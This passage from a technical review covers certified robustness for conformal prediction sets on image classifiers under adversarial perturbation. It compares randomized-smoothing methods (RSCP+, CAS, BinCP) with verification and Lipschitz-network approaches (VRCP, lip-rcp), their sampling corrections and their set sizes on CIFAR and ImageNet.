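Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for scores that jump between 0 and 1 from one noisy copy to the next. Most labels do nothing of the kind. On a photograph of a truck, the score for goldfish is near zero on every copy, and its average is correspondingly easy to estimate. The empirical Bernstein inequality takes advantage of this by using the measured variance V of the N scores:

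b′ = √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) ).

With 256 copies and β = 0.001, b′ is 0.070 for a label whose score never varies, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.116. At these settings, b′ is smaller when the standard deviation of the scores is below about 0.19.

The tighter margin can replace the one in step 4 but not the one in step 2, which concerns the clean test image. The defender doesn't have that image and so can't run the network on it. The tighter margin can still determine whether a set is trivial. In the example with a threshold of 0.30 and 256 copies, it raises the final threshold for a label whose score never varies from a negative number to 0.011, which excludes a label whose score is always zero. The calibration threshold needed to exclude such labels falls from 0.36 to 0.28.

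The table gives average set sizes for RSCP+ with the plain probability score, 256 copies and a 90% target.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius r | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| RSCP+ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 2.29 | 26.06 | 1,000 |
| RSCP+ with PTT and RCT | 2.29 | 18.30 | – |
| RSCP+ with PTT and Bernstein | 2.15 | – | 59.12 |

PTT accounts for most of the reduction in set size on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RCT helps on CIFAR-100 but makes no difference on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, PTT with the plain probability score fails completely without the Bernstein margin. With the APS score, PTT alone reduces the average ImageNet set to 95 labels, and adding the Bernstein margin reduces it to 71. The extra 500 images don't explain the improvement, because plain RSCP+ still returned every label when Yan and colleagues gave it those images as additional calibration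 data.

The correction still adds half a label to PTT's prediction sets on CIFAR-10 and about 50 labels on ImageNet. Without it, PTT gave sets of 1.78, 10.8 and 8.5 labels on attacked images from the three datasets.

Accounting for a limited number of noise samples also changes the best noise level. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.125, uncorrected RSCP gave its smallest sets at σ = 0.125. RSCP+ with PTT and Bernstein gave its smallest at σ = 0.25, averaging 2.15 labels, compared with 3.34 at σ = 0.125, 2.92 at 0.5 and 4.66 at 1.0. When σ is small, the allowance r/σ is large and pushes the threshold close to zero, where a fixed margin enlarges the sets most. Sets also grow with the radius. With σ kept at 2r, the average rose to 3.27 labels at r = 0.25 and 5.56 at r = 0.5.

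### Averages that hide useless sets

The ImageNet average of 59.12 comes from 50 random splits of the images into calibration and test halves, with a standard deviation of 135.87 between splits. Almost exactly these two numbers would result if every set held all 1,000 labels in one split and sets averaged about 40 labels in the other 49. Yan and colleagues confirm that such trivial sets caused the large spread. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of 15.48 for PTT suggests that two of the 50 splits had trivial sets. RCT reduced the standard deviation to 1.08, so part of its gain on CIFAR-100 comes from removing these failures.

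An owner would notice a trivial threshold before deployment. But drawing new calibration sets until one gives a good threshold isn't a safe fix, because it favours sets whose scores happen to be too high, which leads to too little coverage.

These figures may understate the problem. Yan and colleagues used the same 500 PTT images in all 50 splits, so the spread across splits excludes variation from the choice of those images. That variation should matter, since the steep part of the curve covers only about ten of the 500 places.

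In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared RSCP+ with their own method, redrawing the PTT images for every split. They used 1,024 noisy copies and much smaller radii, 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. RSCP+ again returned every label on all three datasets. PTT reduced the average set sizes to 8.4, 26 and 91 labels, but its success depended heavily on the images drawn, and in many splits the sets still contained every label.

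This was a hard test for smoothing because the networks were trained without noise and the noise at test time was weak, with σ between 0.04 and 0.06. The choice was reasonable for users who must use a network as given, but it makes the set sizes hard to compare with those of Yan and colleagues. The finding about the PTT images is more general because it follows from how the transformation works.

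### Buying smaller sets with more passes

More noisy copies shrink the margin directly. Yan and colleagues measured the effect on RSCP+ with PTT.

| Noisy copies | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | – | 39.95 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 2.294 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.094 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.954 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| 2,048 | 1.867 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 1.816 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, using sixteen times as many passes shrinks the average set by only half a label, and the last doubling shrinks it by 0.05. The average is then close to the 1.78 labels that PTT gave with no correction, so more passes would help little. On ImageNet, however, going from 256 copies to 1,024 cuts the average set from 59 labels to 10, which could well decide whether anybody can use it. Some of that fall presumably comes from trivial splits disappearing.

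With only 64 noisy copies of each image, uncorrected RSCP kept its coverage against the attacks that Gendler and colleagues tried. But a proof of coverage has to allow for unlucky noise, and on ImageNet that takes about a thousand passes per image for sets of ten labels. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski estimated that the methods of this period needed even more, around 10,000 passes, to produce acceptable sets. They reduced this number by counting votes, which permits tighter Clopper–Pearson intervals. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still considered 2,000 passes per input often too computationally demanding for deployment.

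## Smaller sets from fewer samples, 2024–2025

For each label, RSCP+ uses only the mean score across the noisy copies of an image. At ICML 2024, Zargarbashi and colleagues presented CAS (CDF-aware sets), which uses the whole cumulative distribution function (CDF) of those scores. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski followed at ICLR 2025 with BinCP (binarized conformal prediction), which only counts how many copies score above a threshold. BinCP discards most of the detail that CAS keeps, yet it gives smaller sets than CAS with far fewer forward passes.

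### Bounding the average from the whole distribution

RSCP's bound must hold for every distribution of scores with the observed mean. Suppose the score for truck averages 0.50 over the noisy copies of an image, and r is half of σ. If the score is 1 on half of the copies and 0 on the rest, an attack could lower the average to 0.31. If the score is 0.50 on every possible copy, an attack can't lower the average, because moving the image changes only how often each noisy copy turns up, not its score. RSCP allows for a fall to 0.31 in both cases.

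CAS separates the two cases by recording more than the mean. The user picks levels 0 = b₀ < b₁ < … < b_m and finds, for each level, the share P_j of noisy copies that score at least b_j. "The score is at least b_j" is an event, so the smoothing bound applies to each share. Weighting the bounded shares by the gaps between levels gives a lower bound on the average under attack:

s̄(x̃, y) ≥ Σ_j (b_j − b_{j−1}) Φ( Φ⁻¹(P_j) − r/σ ).

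Take a truck that scores 0.2 on a quarter of the copies, 0.5 on half of them and 0.8 on the last quarter. The mean is again 0.50. All copies reach 0.2, 75% reach 0.5 and 25% reach 0.8. An attack can lower the 75% to 56.9% and the 25% to 12.0%, so the average stays above

0.2 + 0.3 × 0.569 + 0.3 × 0.120 = 0.41.

The bound from the mean alone is 0.31. The new bound is never worse, apart from a small loss from rounding scores down to the nearest level. Because the function Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) is convex, bounding the shares first and then averaging gives a bound at least as high as averaging first. The two bounds are equal only when every score is 0 or 1.

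Kumar and colleagues derived this bound in 2020 to certify a classifier's confidence. It needs no extra forward passes, because the mean and the shares are computed from the same copies.

### Bounding calibration scores or test scores

A method can allow for the attack at test time or during calibration. RSCP+ does it at test time. It takes the threshold from ordinary calibration scores and computes, for each label of the incoming image, an upper bound on the clean image's score. The alternative is to compute a lower bound on the score of each calibration image's true label, take the threshold from those bounds, and compare the incoming image's plain average score with it.

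The second way is valid because the clean test image also has a lower bound, although nobody can compute it. That bound is exchangeable with the calibration images' bounds, so it reaches the threshold with probability at least 1−α. When it does, the true label stays in the set, because the attacked image's average can't be below that bound.

Bounding the calibration scores saves some arithmetic because it takes one bound per calibration image, computed before deployment, instead of one bound per label for every new image. With 204 calibration images and 100 test images from CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the total time from 3.08 to 0.94 seconds. These times evidently exclude the roughly three million forward passes, so the saving is tiny compared with the time spent running the network.

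The choice matters more for set size because of the sample correction. CAS needs a margin that holds for all the shares P_j at once, which the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.0001, the margin is 0.022. For example, the label "goldfish" might score zero on every copy of a truck photograph. If the bound is applied to the test scores, each true goldfish share could still be as high as 0.022, and an attack might have lowered it to that value, so the upper bound for goldfish is 0.066. With 1,000 labels, hundreds of irrelevant ones could enter the set this way.

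If the bound is applied to the calibration scores, the test image needs only a margin for its plain average. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a margin of about 0.002 for goldfish. The wide margin then applies only to the scores of the calibration images' true labels, which are more spread out and less affected by it. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that bounding the calibration scores made CAS's corrected sets clearly smaller but made no difference for RSCP.

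### How far CAS got

Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet, and averaged results over 100 random calibration sets. CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius and coverage target they tried, and the difference grew with the radius. They also extended CAS to cover tampering with the calibration data, which RSCP does not cover.

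Most of these comparisons left out the sample correction, because the original RSCP had none. They show that the new bound is tighter, but not how large the sets would be with a valid guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with the correction, RSCP's sets grew to nearly all ten labels at large radii, while CAS's stayed small. The 2024 paper gives only uncorrected results for ImageNet.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later ran the missing test and found that CAS, with 2,000 noisy copies and a 90% coverage target, returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) got the same result in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* with 1,024 copies at a radius of only 0.02.

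The margin probably explains this. With 2,000 copies, it is about 0.05 on every share, so a calibration image whose true label scores above zero on only a few copies gets a lower bound at or near zero. If a tenth of the calibration images are like that, the threshold is also near zero and every label passes. With noise at σ = 0.5, an ImageNet network is 57% accurate, so a tenth of its true labels may well have very low scores.

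### Counting the copies that pass

BinCP replaces the average score with a count. A noisy copy passes for a label if the label's score on it is at least τ. The label enters the prediction set of a clean image if at least a share p of the copies pass:

C(x) = { y : Pr[ s(x + v, y) ≥ τ ] ≥ p }.

The user fixes one of the two numbers and calibrates the other. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski fixed p at 0.6 in their image experiments and report that small changes to p made no difference.

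With p fixed, each calibration image supplies the highest τ at which its true label would still enter. Suppose ten noisy copies of a truck give these scores:

0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.33, 0.20, 0.08

Six of the ten must pass, so this image's value is 0.55. The user repeats this for all the calibration images and takes the k-th lowest value as τ, as in split conformal prediction.

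If τ is fixed instead, p is the k-th lowest value, across images, of the share of an image's noisy copies that pass τ. The two methods give the same pairs (p, τ) if the scores vary continuously. Either way, calibration amounts to ordinary conformal prediction with a new score, so the counting argument gives 1−α coverage on clean images with any number of noisy copies and no sample correction.

PTT, the score transformation in RSCP+, already turned each copy's score into nearly a yes-or-no vote because its curve was steep. BinCP makes the cut-off completely sharp and, with p fixed, finds its position from the calibration images, so it needs no separate set of 500 labelled images. It also accepts scores without upper or lower limits, such as a network's raw outputs, which CAS and RSCP+ cannot use. In practice this helped little, since raw outputs gave larger sets than plain probabilities at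 every radius.

### One certified bound for all inputs

Under attack, the share of passing copies can fall. Whether a copy passes is an event, so the exact smoothing bound from 2019 applies directly. With p = 0.6, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a share of 0.6 can fall no lower than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5 ) = Φ(0.253 − 0.5) = 0.403.

The robust set therefore includes any label for which about 40% or more of the noisy copies pass, with τ unchanged. Robust coverage follows because, with probability at least 1−α, at least 60% of the clean image's copies pass for the true label. Whenever that happens, at least 40.3% of the copies of any attacked image within the radius also pass.

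The figure 0.403 depends on p, r and σ but not on the image, the label or the network, so one calculation serves for every input. It also makes no difference whether the bound goes on the calibration scores or on the test scores. On the test side, a label with observed share p̃ enters if

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p̃) + r/σ ) ≥ p.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides, subtracting r/σ and applying Φ again turns this into

p̃ ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

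which is the rule above. On the calibration side, every share goes through the same increasing function. The order of the shares doesn't change, so the k-th lowest lower bound is the lower bound of the k-th lowest share. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that this works whenever the lower bound exactly undoes the upper bound, and that Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a kind of random bit-flipping for graph data all meet the condition.

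They present the single bound as an advance on methods that certify each point separately. That description fits CAS, which needs a separate calculation for each calibration image, but RSCP already used one allowance, r/σ, for all inputs. The larger gain over RSCP+ comes from the sample correction.

### The Clopper–Pearson correction

A robust guarantee requires the exact share of copies that pass, but the program has only a count. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published an exact interval for estimating a share from a count, based directly on the binomial distribution. If none of 150 copies pass for goldfish, the upper limit on goldfish's true share is the largest share for which the probability of seeing no passes is still at least the permitted failure probability. When that probability is 0.00009, the limit is 0.060, compared with 0.176 from Hoeffding's inequality.

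BinCP needs a lower limit for every calibration image and an upper limit for every label of the test image. The user chooses a total failure probability η, divides it equally among the limits, so that each gets η/(n + K) for n calibration images and K labels, and calibrates for coverage of 1−α+η. When p is fixed, one calculation covers all the calibration images, because the same share of copies passes for each of them by construction.

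The table works through the example with 100 calibration images, ten labels and η = 0.01. The last column assumes τ = 0.30. At most three of the ten labels can then pass on any one copy, so a high required count excludes some labels from the set.

| Noisy copies | p after correction | Lowest share under attack | Copies that must pass | Most labels a set can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.371 | 0.203 | 3 (5%) | 10 (all) |
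| 150 | 0.444 | 0.261 | 20 (13%) | 10 (all) |
| 500 | 0.516 | 0.323 | 123 (25%) | 10 (all) |
| 2,000 | 0.558 | 0.362 | 644 (32%) | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.582 | 0.384 | 3,661 (37%) | 8 |
| exact share | 0.600 | 0.403 | 40% | 7 |

The attack lowers the required share from 60% to 40%. With 150 copies, the correction's two limits lower it by even more, to 13%. This threshold still excludes a label like goldfish, which passes on no copies. RSCP+ with 256 copies and no transformation could not exclude even such a label.

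The division over labels looks unnecessary, because coverage requires only the true label's upper limit to hold, and RSCP+ needs margins for that label alone. The division has little effect, though. Going from ten labels to 1,000 lowers the number of copies that must pass from 20 of 150 to 16, as would increasing the calibration set to about 1,100 images.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also compared the intervals in simulations. For scores drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and a cut-off of at least 0.6, Clopper–Pearson had a smaller error with 100 samples than Bernstein had with 250. The two errors are not quite comparable, because Clopper–Pearson bounds a proportion and Bernstein bounds a mean, but the set sizes also favour Clopper–Pearson.

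### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives average set sizes for a 90% coverage target, with 2,000 noisy copies, the plain probability score and full sample correction. Each network was trained with noise of the same σ. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski ran both methods with 100 to 250 calibration images and 100 random splits. They say they chose 2,000 copies and 90% coverage to favour CAS.

| Radius r | CAS, σ = 0.12 | BinCP, σ = 0.12 | CAS, σ = 0.25 | BinCP, σ = 0.25 | CAS, σ = 0.5 | BinCP, σ = 0.5 |
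|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 2.43 |
| 0.12 | 1.84 | 1.67 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 2.95 | 2.56 |
| 0.18 | 2.76 | 1.95 | 2.41 | 2.13 | 3.07 | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 7.08 | 2.37 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 3.27 | 2.84 |
| 0.37 | – | – | 3.87 | 2.86 | 3.72 | 3.18 |
| 0.50 | – | – | 7.82 | 3.48 | 4.22 | 3.52 |
| 0.75 | – | – | – | – | 5.71 | 4.29 |

BinCP's sets are smaller than CAS's throughout. The difference is modest when r is well below σ and large when r is about twice σ. In the latter case, CAS's sets include most of the ten labels, while BinCP's include two to four.

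A higher coverage target widens the difference in set size. At 95%, with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, CAS averaged 6.7 labels and BinCP 3.3. At σ = 0.12 and the same radius, CAS returned every label, while BinCP averaged 3.2. Higher coverage requires a threshold that admits harder images, whose true labels have low scores. For CAS, this brings the threshold close to zero, where a fixed margin enlarges the sets most. BinCP can instead lower τ and keep the required share unchanged, well above zero.

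Both methods exceed their target coverage. With σ = 0.25, r = 0.25, and a 90% target, measured coverage was 97% for BinCP and 98% for CAS.

CAS's sets grow considerably with fewer than 2,000 noisy copies, whereas BinCP still gives small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150. The two methods' set sizes are closer at higher sample counts, which suggests that much of BinCP's advantage comes from its smaller correction for finite sampling.

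BinCP also did better than RSCP+ with PTT, though in a setting less favourable to PTT than the original one. Yan and colleagues had used 5,250 labelled images for PTT and calibration together. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski considered that unrealistic and used about 380, including 200 for PTT. Adding a PTT score to BinCP gave slightly smaller sets at larger radii.

With BinCP, the APS score produces only slightly larger sets than plain probabilities do. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the sets averaged 2.54 labels with APS and 2.39 with plain probabilities. APS gave more even coverage across classes in earlier tests, so for some users the extra 0.15 labels per set will be worth it.

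### Choosing the noise level

Weak noise gives the smallest sets at small radii, but those sets grow faster as the radius increases. At r = 0.06, BinCP's sets average 1.48 labels with σ = 0.12 and 2.43 with σ = 0.5. By r = 0.5, the averages for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 are almost equal.

The old rule of σ = 2r adds more noise than BinCP needs. At r = 0.25, the rule gives σ = 0.5 and an average set size of 2.84 labels, while σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25 both give about 2.4. CAS is more sensitive to low σ, averaging 7.08 labels at σ = 0.12 and 2.79 at σ = 0.25.

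When the noise is too weak relative to r, the lowest share under attack drops below the Clopper–Pearson limit for a label that never passes, and every label enters the prediction set. With 2,000 copies and the settings of the worked example, this happens at r = 2.7σ. This is consistent with measurements in which BinCP with the APS score returned all ten labels at σ = 0.12 and r = 0.37, and at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.75, where r is about three times σ.

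Using fewer copies lowers the limit. With 150 copies it is about 1.4σ, so a radius of 0.25 needs σ of at least 0.18, and the table's 2.37 labels at σ = 0.12 cannot be achieved under these settings. Saving forward passes therefore requires stronger noise, which removes image detail and makes sets larger.

The noise level in training should match the level used for smoothing, but BinCP tolerates a mismatch better than CAS. At r = 0.25, a network trained at σ = 0.25 and smoothed at σ = 0.12 gave sets averaging 2.9 labels with BinCP and 9.5 with CAS. Training at 0.12 and smoothing at 0.25 was worse, with BinCP averaging 6.3 labels and CAS returning all ten.

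### Why many labels raise the price

On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared the methods at 85% coverage because CAS with correction gave only trivial sets at 90%. BinCP's sets were smaller at every radius, and its corrected sets were close in size to its uncorrected ones. Without correction, the two methods gave similar sets, so the sample correction accounts for nearly all of the difference between them on this dataset.

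They attribute the difficulty of ImageNet to dividing the failure probability among 1,000 labels. For BinCP, this can explain only a small part of the difficulty, because the division lowers the requirement from 20 of 150 copies to 16. A larger part must come from the number of wrong labels that could enter the set. Lowering the required share from 40% to 13% can add at most nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10 but up to 999 on ImageNet, where many classes are similar, such as breeds of dog. True labels also get lower probabilities when there are more classes, so τ is lower and more labels pass on each copy.

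### Exact smoothing for the ℓ1 norm

One version of BinCP needs no sample correction. It covers attacks measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and uses a method with uniform noise that Levine and Feizi published in 2021. An attack of radius r lowers the share of passing copies by at most r/(2λ), where λ sets the width of the noise. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, λ is 0.87, so an attack of radius 0.25 can lower a share of 0.6 to 0.456. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, the share could fall to 0.403.

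The noise in different pixels does not have to be independent, so a single random number can determine all of it. Digital images have only 256 brightness levels, so only a limited set of values for that number matters. The program runs the network once for each of these values and computes the exact share instead of estimating it from random samples. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that this method gave much smaller sets on CIFAR-10 than Gaussian noise at every ℓ1 radius. It removes the margin for sampling error but still requires repeated passes through the network. The number of passes grows with the width of the noise and can reach the hundreds.

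The ℓ1 guarantee is also much narrower than the ℓ2 guarantee with the same radius. An ℓ1 budget of 0.25 lets an attacker change 64 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one brightness level each, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 is more than enough to change all of them by one level. Exact smoothing suits attacks that alter a few pixels but offers very little protection against changes spread over the whole image.

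### What 150 passes still cost

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski list as a limitation that BinCP is computationally intensive even with 150 passes per input. The running time depends on the network. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) timed a large denoiser and classifier on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Processing 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds with one pass per image and 71 minutes with 128. Their single-pass method gives sets about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 passes.

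## Guarantees computed from the network's weights, 2024–2025

Randomized smoothing works without access to a network's weights but requires repeated forward passes. A defender who has the weights can use them to calculate how far an attack could move each score. Verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), presented by Jeary and colleagues at NeurIPS 2024, does this with software for verifying neural networks. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, by Massena and colleagues (ICML 2025), introduces lip-rcp, which uses networks built so that their outputs cannot change faster than their inputs. Neither method adds noise, so neither needs a correction for sampling error.

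### Following the ball through the network

A verifier computes a range that contains every output the network could give for images within a fixed distance of a given image. The simplest kind passes intervals from layer to layer. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units in the next layer both double it, so each lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the output is the difference between the two units, it is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4.

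CROWN, the verifier behind VRCP, avoids this mistake by bounding each unit with linear expressions in the input, so the two doubled pixels cancel. It still replaces each bend in the network's activation functions with straight lines above and below, and the slack from these lines builds up with depth. The guarantee still holds when a range is too wide, but the prediction sets contain more labels.

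### Verification at test time or at calibration

VRCP can use its bounds at either of the two steps where smoothing methods use theirs. In the test-time version, the verifier computes an upper bound on each label's score over all images within r of the incoming image, and VRCP includes the label in the set if this bound reaches the ordinary threshold. The clean image is one of those images, so the true label's bound can't be below its score on the clean image.

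The calibration version, like CAS, does the extra computation before deployment, and it takes the threshold from lower bounds on the calibration scores. In the vehicle example, if the second-lowest bound were 0.22, the threshold would be 0.22 instead of 0.31. A deployed device then needs only one forward pass per image. But the owner has to fix r in advance, while the test-time version can use a different radius for every image.

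This difference in timing matters because verification is slow. On an Nvidia A40 graphics card, it took 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 7.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 image, compared with 0.09 seconds for computing smoothed scores. On TinyImageNet, a faster but looser verifier took 0.2 seconds, about the same as the 0.24 seconds for smoothed scores. The test-time version therefore does not save computation. The calibration version would take about 38 minutes to verify 4,500 calibration images on CIFAR-10 and nine hours on CIFAR-100, but it would need to do so only once.

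### What VRCP achieved

The table shows results under projected gradient descent attacks for a 90% target, averaged over 50 random splits.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius r | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy of the network | 76.5% | 55.7% | 29.7% |
| Coverage, ordinary sets | 87.8% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Average size, ordinary sets | 1.72 of 10 | 6.7 of 100 | 38 of 200 |
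| Coverage, VRCP at test time | 98.6% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Average size, VRCP at test time | 4.45 | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| Coverage, VRCP at calibration | 99.5% | 98.3% | 96.5% |
| Average size, VRCP at calibration | 5.02 | 23.7 | 77.8 |

VRCP's sets were smaller than those of RSCP+ with PTT on the same networks, and their average size hardly varied between splits. They were roughly two to three and a half times as large as ordinary sets, although the attack lowered the coverage of ordinary sets by only one or two points. A stronger attack might have lowered it further, but VRCP's coverage of 96% to 99% against a 90% target suggests that much of the extra size came from loose bounds.

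The radii are also tiny. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, an attacker can change 58 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level each.

Unlike RSCP+, VRCP works with any norm that the verifier supports, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, the test-time version averaged 2.26 labels with 94.7% coverage, while ordinary sets averaged 1.74 labels with 87.2%. This radius is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an attacker who must submit an 8-bit file could not make a change that small.

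VRCP also works for regression, where it predicts an interval instead of a set of labels. Two networks estimate a low and a high percentile of the answer, and the score is how far the true value lies inside the interval between these estimates. The verifier then finds how low the lower estimate and how high the upper one could go. Jeary and colleagues tested this on simulated games in which small networks predict the agents' total reward over five steps. In a game with two cooperating agents and one opponent, ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.04 cut the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals from 90% to 74.5%. The calibration version of VRCP covered 96.6%, with intervals 0.81 long instead of 0.49.

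### The limit on network size

The image classifiers in these tests had only four to six layers. Their low accuracy made the prediction sets large even without an attack, with 38 of 200 labels on TinyImageNet. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that on large networks, exact verification becomes infeasible and approximate verification too loose to be useful. Massena and colleagues could not run VRCP on ImageNet, and CROWN ran out of memory on their CIFAR-10 network with 10.7 million parameters.

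Verification is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Practical verifiers, especially the CROWN family, have nevertheless improved rapidly (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026). VRCP works with any verifier, so better ones would shrink its prediction sets without changing the method.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Lip-rcp avoids verification by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound for the whole network, but the bound is usually too large to be useful. For fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is more than 600 million, though the network's true constant may be far smaller. Finding the true constant is NP-hard.

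Massena and colleagues instead constrain the weights during training so that every layer, and therefore the whole network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They also push the layers towards preserving distances, which keeps this limit close to the network's real behaviour. In a small timing test, the constraints lengthened training by 10% to 20%, depending on batch size. After training, the network can be exported as ordinary weights, so a forward pass takes no more computation than in an unconstrained network of the same design.

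The method requires the owner to train a special network, whereas smoothing works with any model. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method excludes ordinary vision transformers. It also covers only ℓ2 attacks.

### One margin for every image

Let f_y(x) be the network's raw output for label y, and let the score depend on this output alone. If the network's constant is L_n and the score's constant is L_s, an attack of radius r changes the output by at most L_n r, and the score by at most L_s times that:

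| s(x̃, y) − s(x, y) | ≤ L_n · L_s · r.

Massena and colleagues use a sigmoid score,

s(x, y) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−(f_y(x) − b)/T) ),

where b sets the midpoint and T the steepness. Its slope is s(1 − s)/T, which is greatest at s = 0.5, so L_s = 1/(4T). With T = 0.1, L_s is 2.5. For a network with L_n = 1 and a radius of 0.02, the margin is

1 × 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05.

Subtracting a margin of 0.05 lowers a threshold of 0.30 to 0.25. This margin has the same form as RSCP's allowance r/σ, except that RSCP limits the slope by averaging over noise. Because the margin is the same for every image, the defender can apply it at calibration or at test time with the same result.

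The fixed margin is wasteful away from the middle of the sigmoid, where the score changes more slowly. A threshold of 0.05 would fall to zero and admit every label. Applying the allowance to the raw output first avoids this at no extra cost. The output can move by 0.02, which is 0.2 after division by T, and converting back to scores lowers the threshold from 0.05 only to 0.041. In this form b and T drop out completely. If τ is the threshold on the raw output, the robust set is simply

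C_r(x̃) = { y : f_y(x̃) ≥ τ − r }.

The usual softmax score is harder to bound because it depends on all the outputs. The worst-case bound assumes that the output for one label falls by r while all the others rise by r, which a single attack may be unable to cause. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.03, a constrained network with 25 million parameters gave robust sets averaging 1.72 labels with the sigmoid and 2.38 with softmax. Ordinary sets from an unconstrained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, averaged about 1.1 labels with either score.

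The same constant also bounds the effect of tampering with the calibration images. If an attacker can alter at most k of them, each by a distance of at most r, the defender can compute and use the lowest threshold that the unaltered images could have given. With 4,750 CIFAR-10 calibration images and r = 0.25, the average set size stayed at 2.07 labels when allowing for six altered images and rose to 2.19 when allowing for 50.

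### ImageNet in one pass

Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with CAS, which bounds scores using their whole distribution over noisy copies. For a 90% target at r = 0.02, they got these results on ImageNet:

| | Average set size | Coverage | Images used | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, 1,024 noisy copies | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 7.92 |
| lip-rcp | 111 of 1,000 | 97.4% | 50,000 | 0.012 |

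The smaller image sample for CAS does not explain the difference, because lip-rcp averaged 118.5 labels when it too had only 500 images.

Lip-rcp was 660 times as fast, and its sets excluded most labels. But a list of 111 labels would help few users, and the guarantee covers only very small changes to the input. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.02 lets an attacker change 26 of them by one brightness level. Even this small allowance pushed coverage more than seven points above the target, probably because a network whose outputs change slowly cannot spread them far apart, so many true labels have outputs just below the threshold.

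### Auditing ordinary sets

A model owner who wants small prediction sets can keep the ordinary conformal sets and assess how much coverage they might lose under attack. Massena and colleagues do this with an audit that uses m labelled images separate from the calibration set.

For each of these images, the safe radius is the largest attack radius at which the true label is certain to remain in the ordinary set. With a constrained network, it equals the amount by which the label's raw output exceeds τ. If the output is 0.5 above τ, no attack with a radius below 0.5 can remove the label. The share of images whose safe radius is at least r estimates a lower bound on coverage under any attack of radius r.

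The estimate needs a margin because the images are only a sample. For one radius, an exact binomial limit is enough. To cover every radius at once, the proof relies on the true floor never rising as r grows. Controlling at most m − 1 radii is then enough, if they are chosen so that the floor falls by no more than 1/m between one and the next. The same calculation also gives an upper limit on coverage, so the proof splits the permitted failure probability δ into 2m − 2 parts. The theorem in the main text omits the 1/m that the proof in the appendix requires, but with 5,000 images this term is only 0.02 percentage points.

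If 4,000 of 5,000 audit images have a safe radius of at least 0.1 and δ is 0.0001, the audit guarantees coverage of about 77% against any attack of radius 0.1. The same audit also guarantees a minimum coverage for every other radius, so the owner doesn't need to guess the attacker's strength beforehand. Fixing a single radius in advance would raise the 77% figure by only about one percentage point.

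The floor applies to the calibration set in use. It does not prevent the loss of coverage, and its tightness depends on how tight the bounds on the scores are. On CIFAR-10, constrained networks gave higher floors than CROWN did on VRCP's small network. For the larger datasets, Massena and colleagues could compute the floors only with constrained networks.

### An error in two earlier theorems

Massena and colleagues found the same mistake in two earlier attempts at such a floor, and they describe it as a kind of overfitting. One attempt is the second theorem of Gendler and colleagues, which applies to smoothed scores without the looser threshold. The other is a similar result in the CAS paper.

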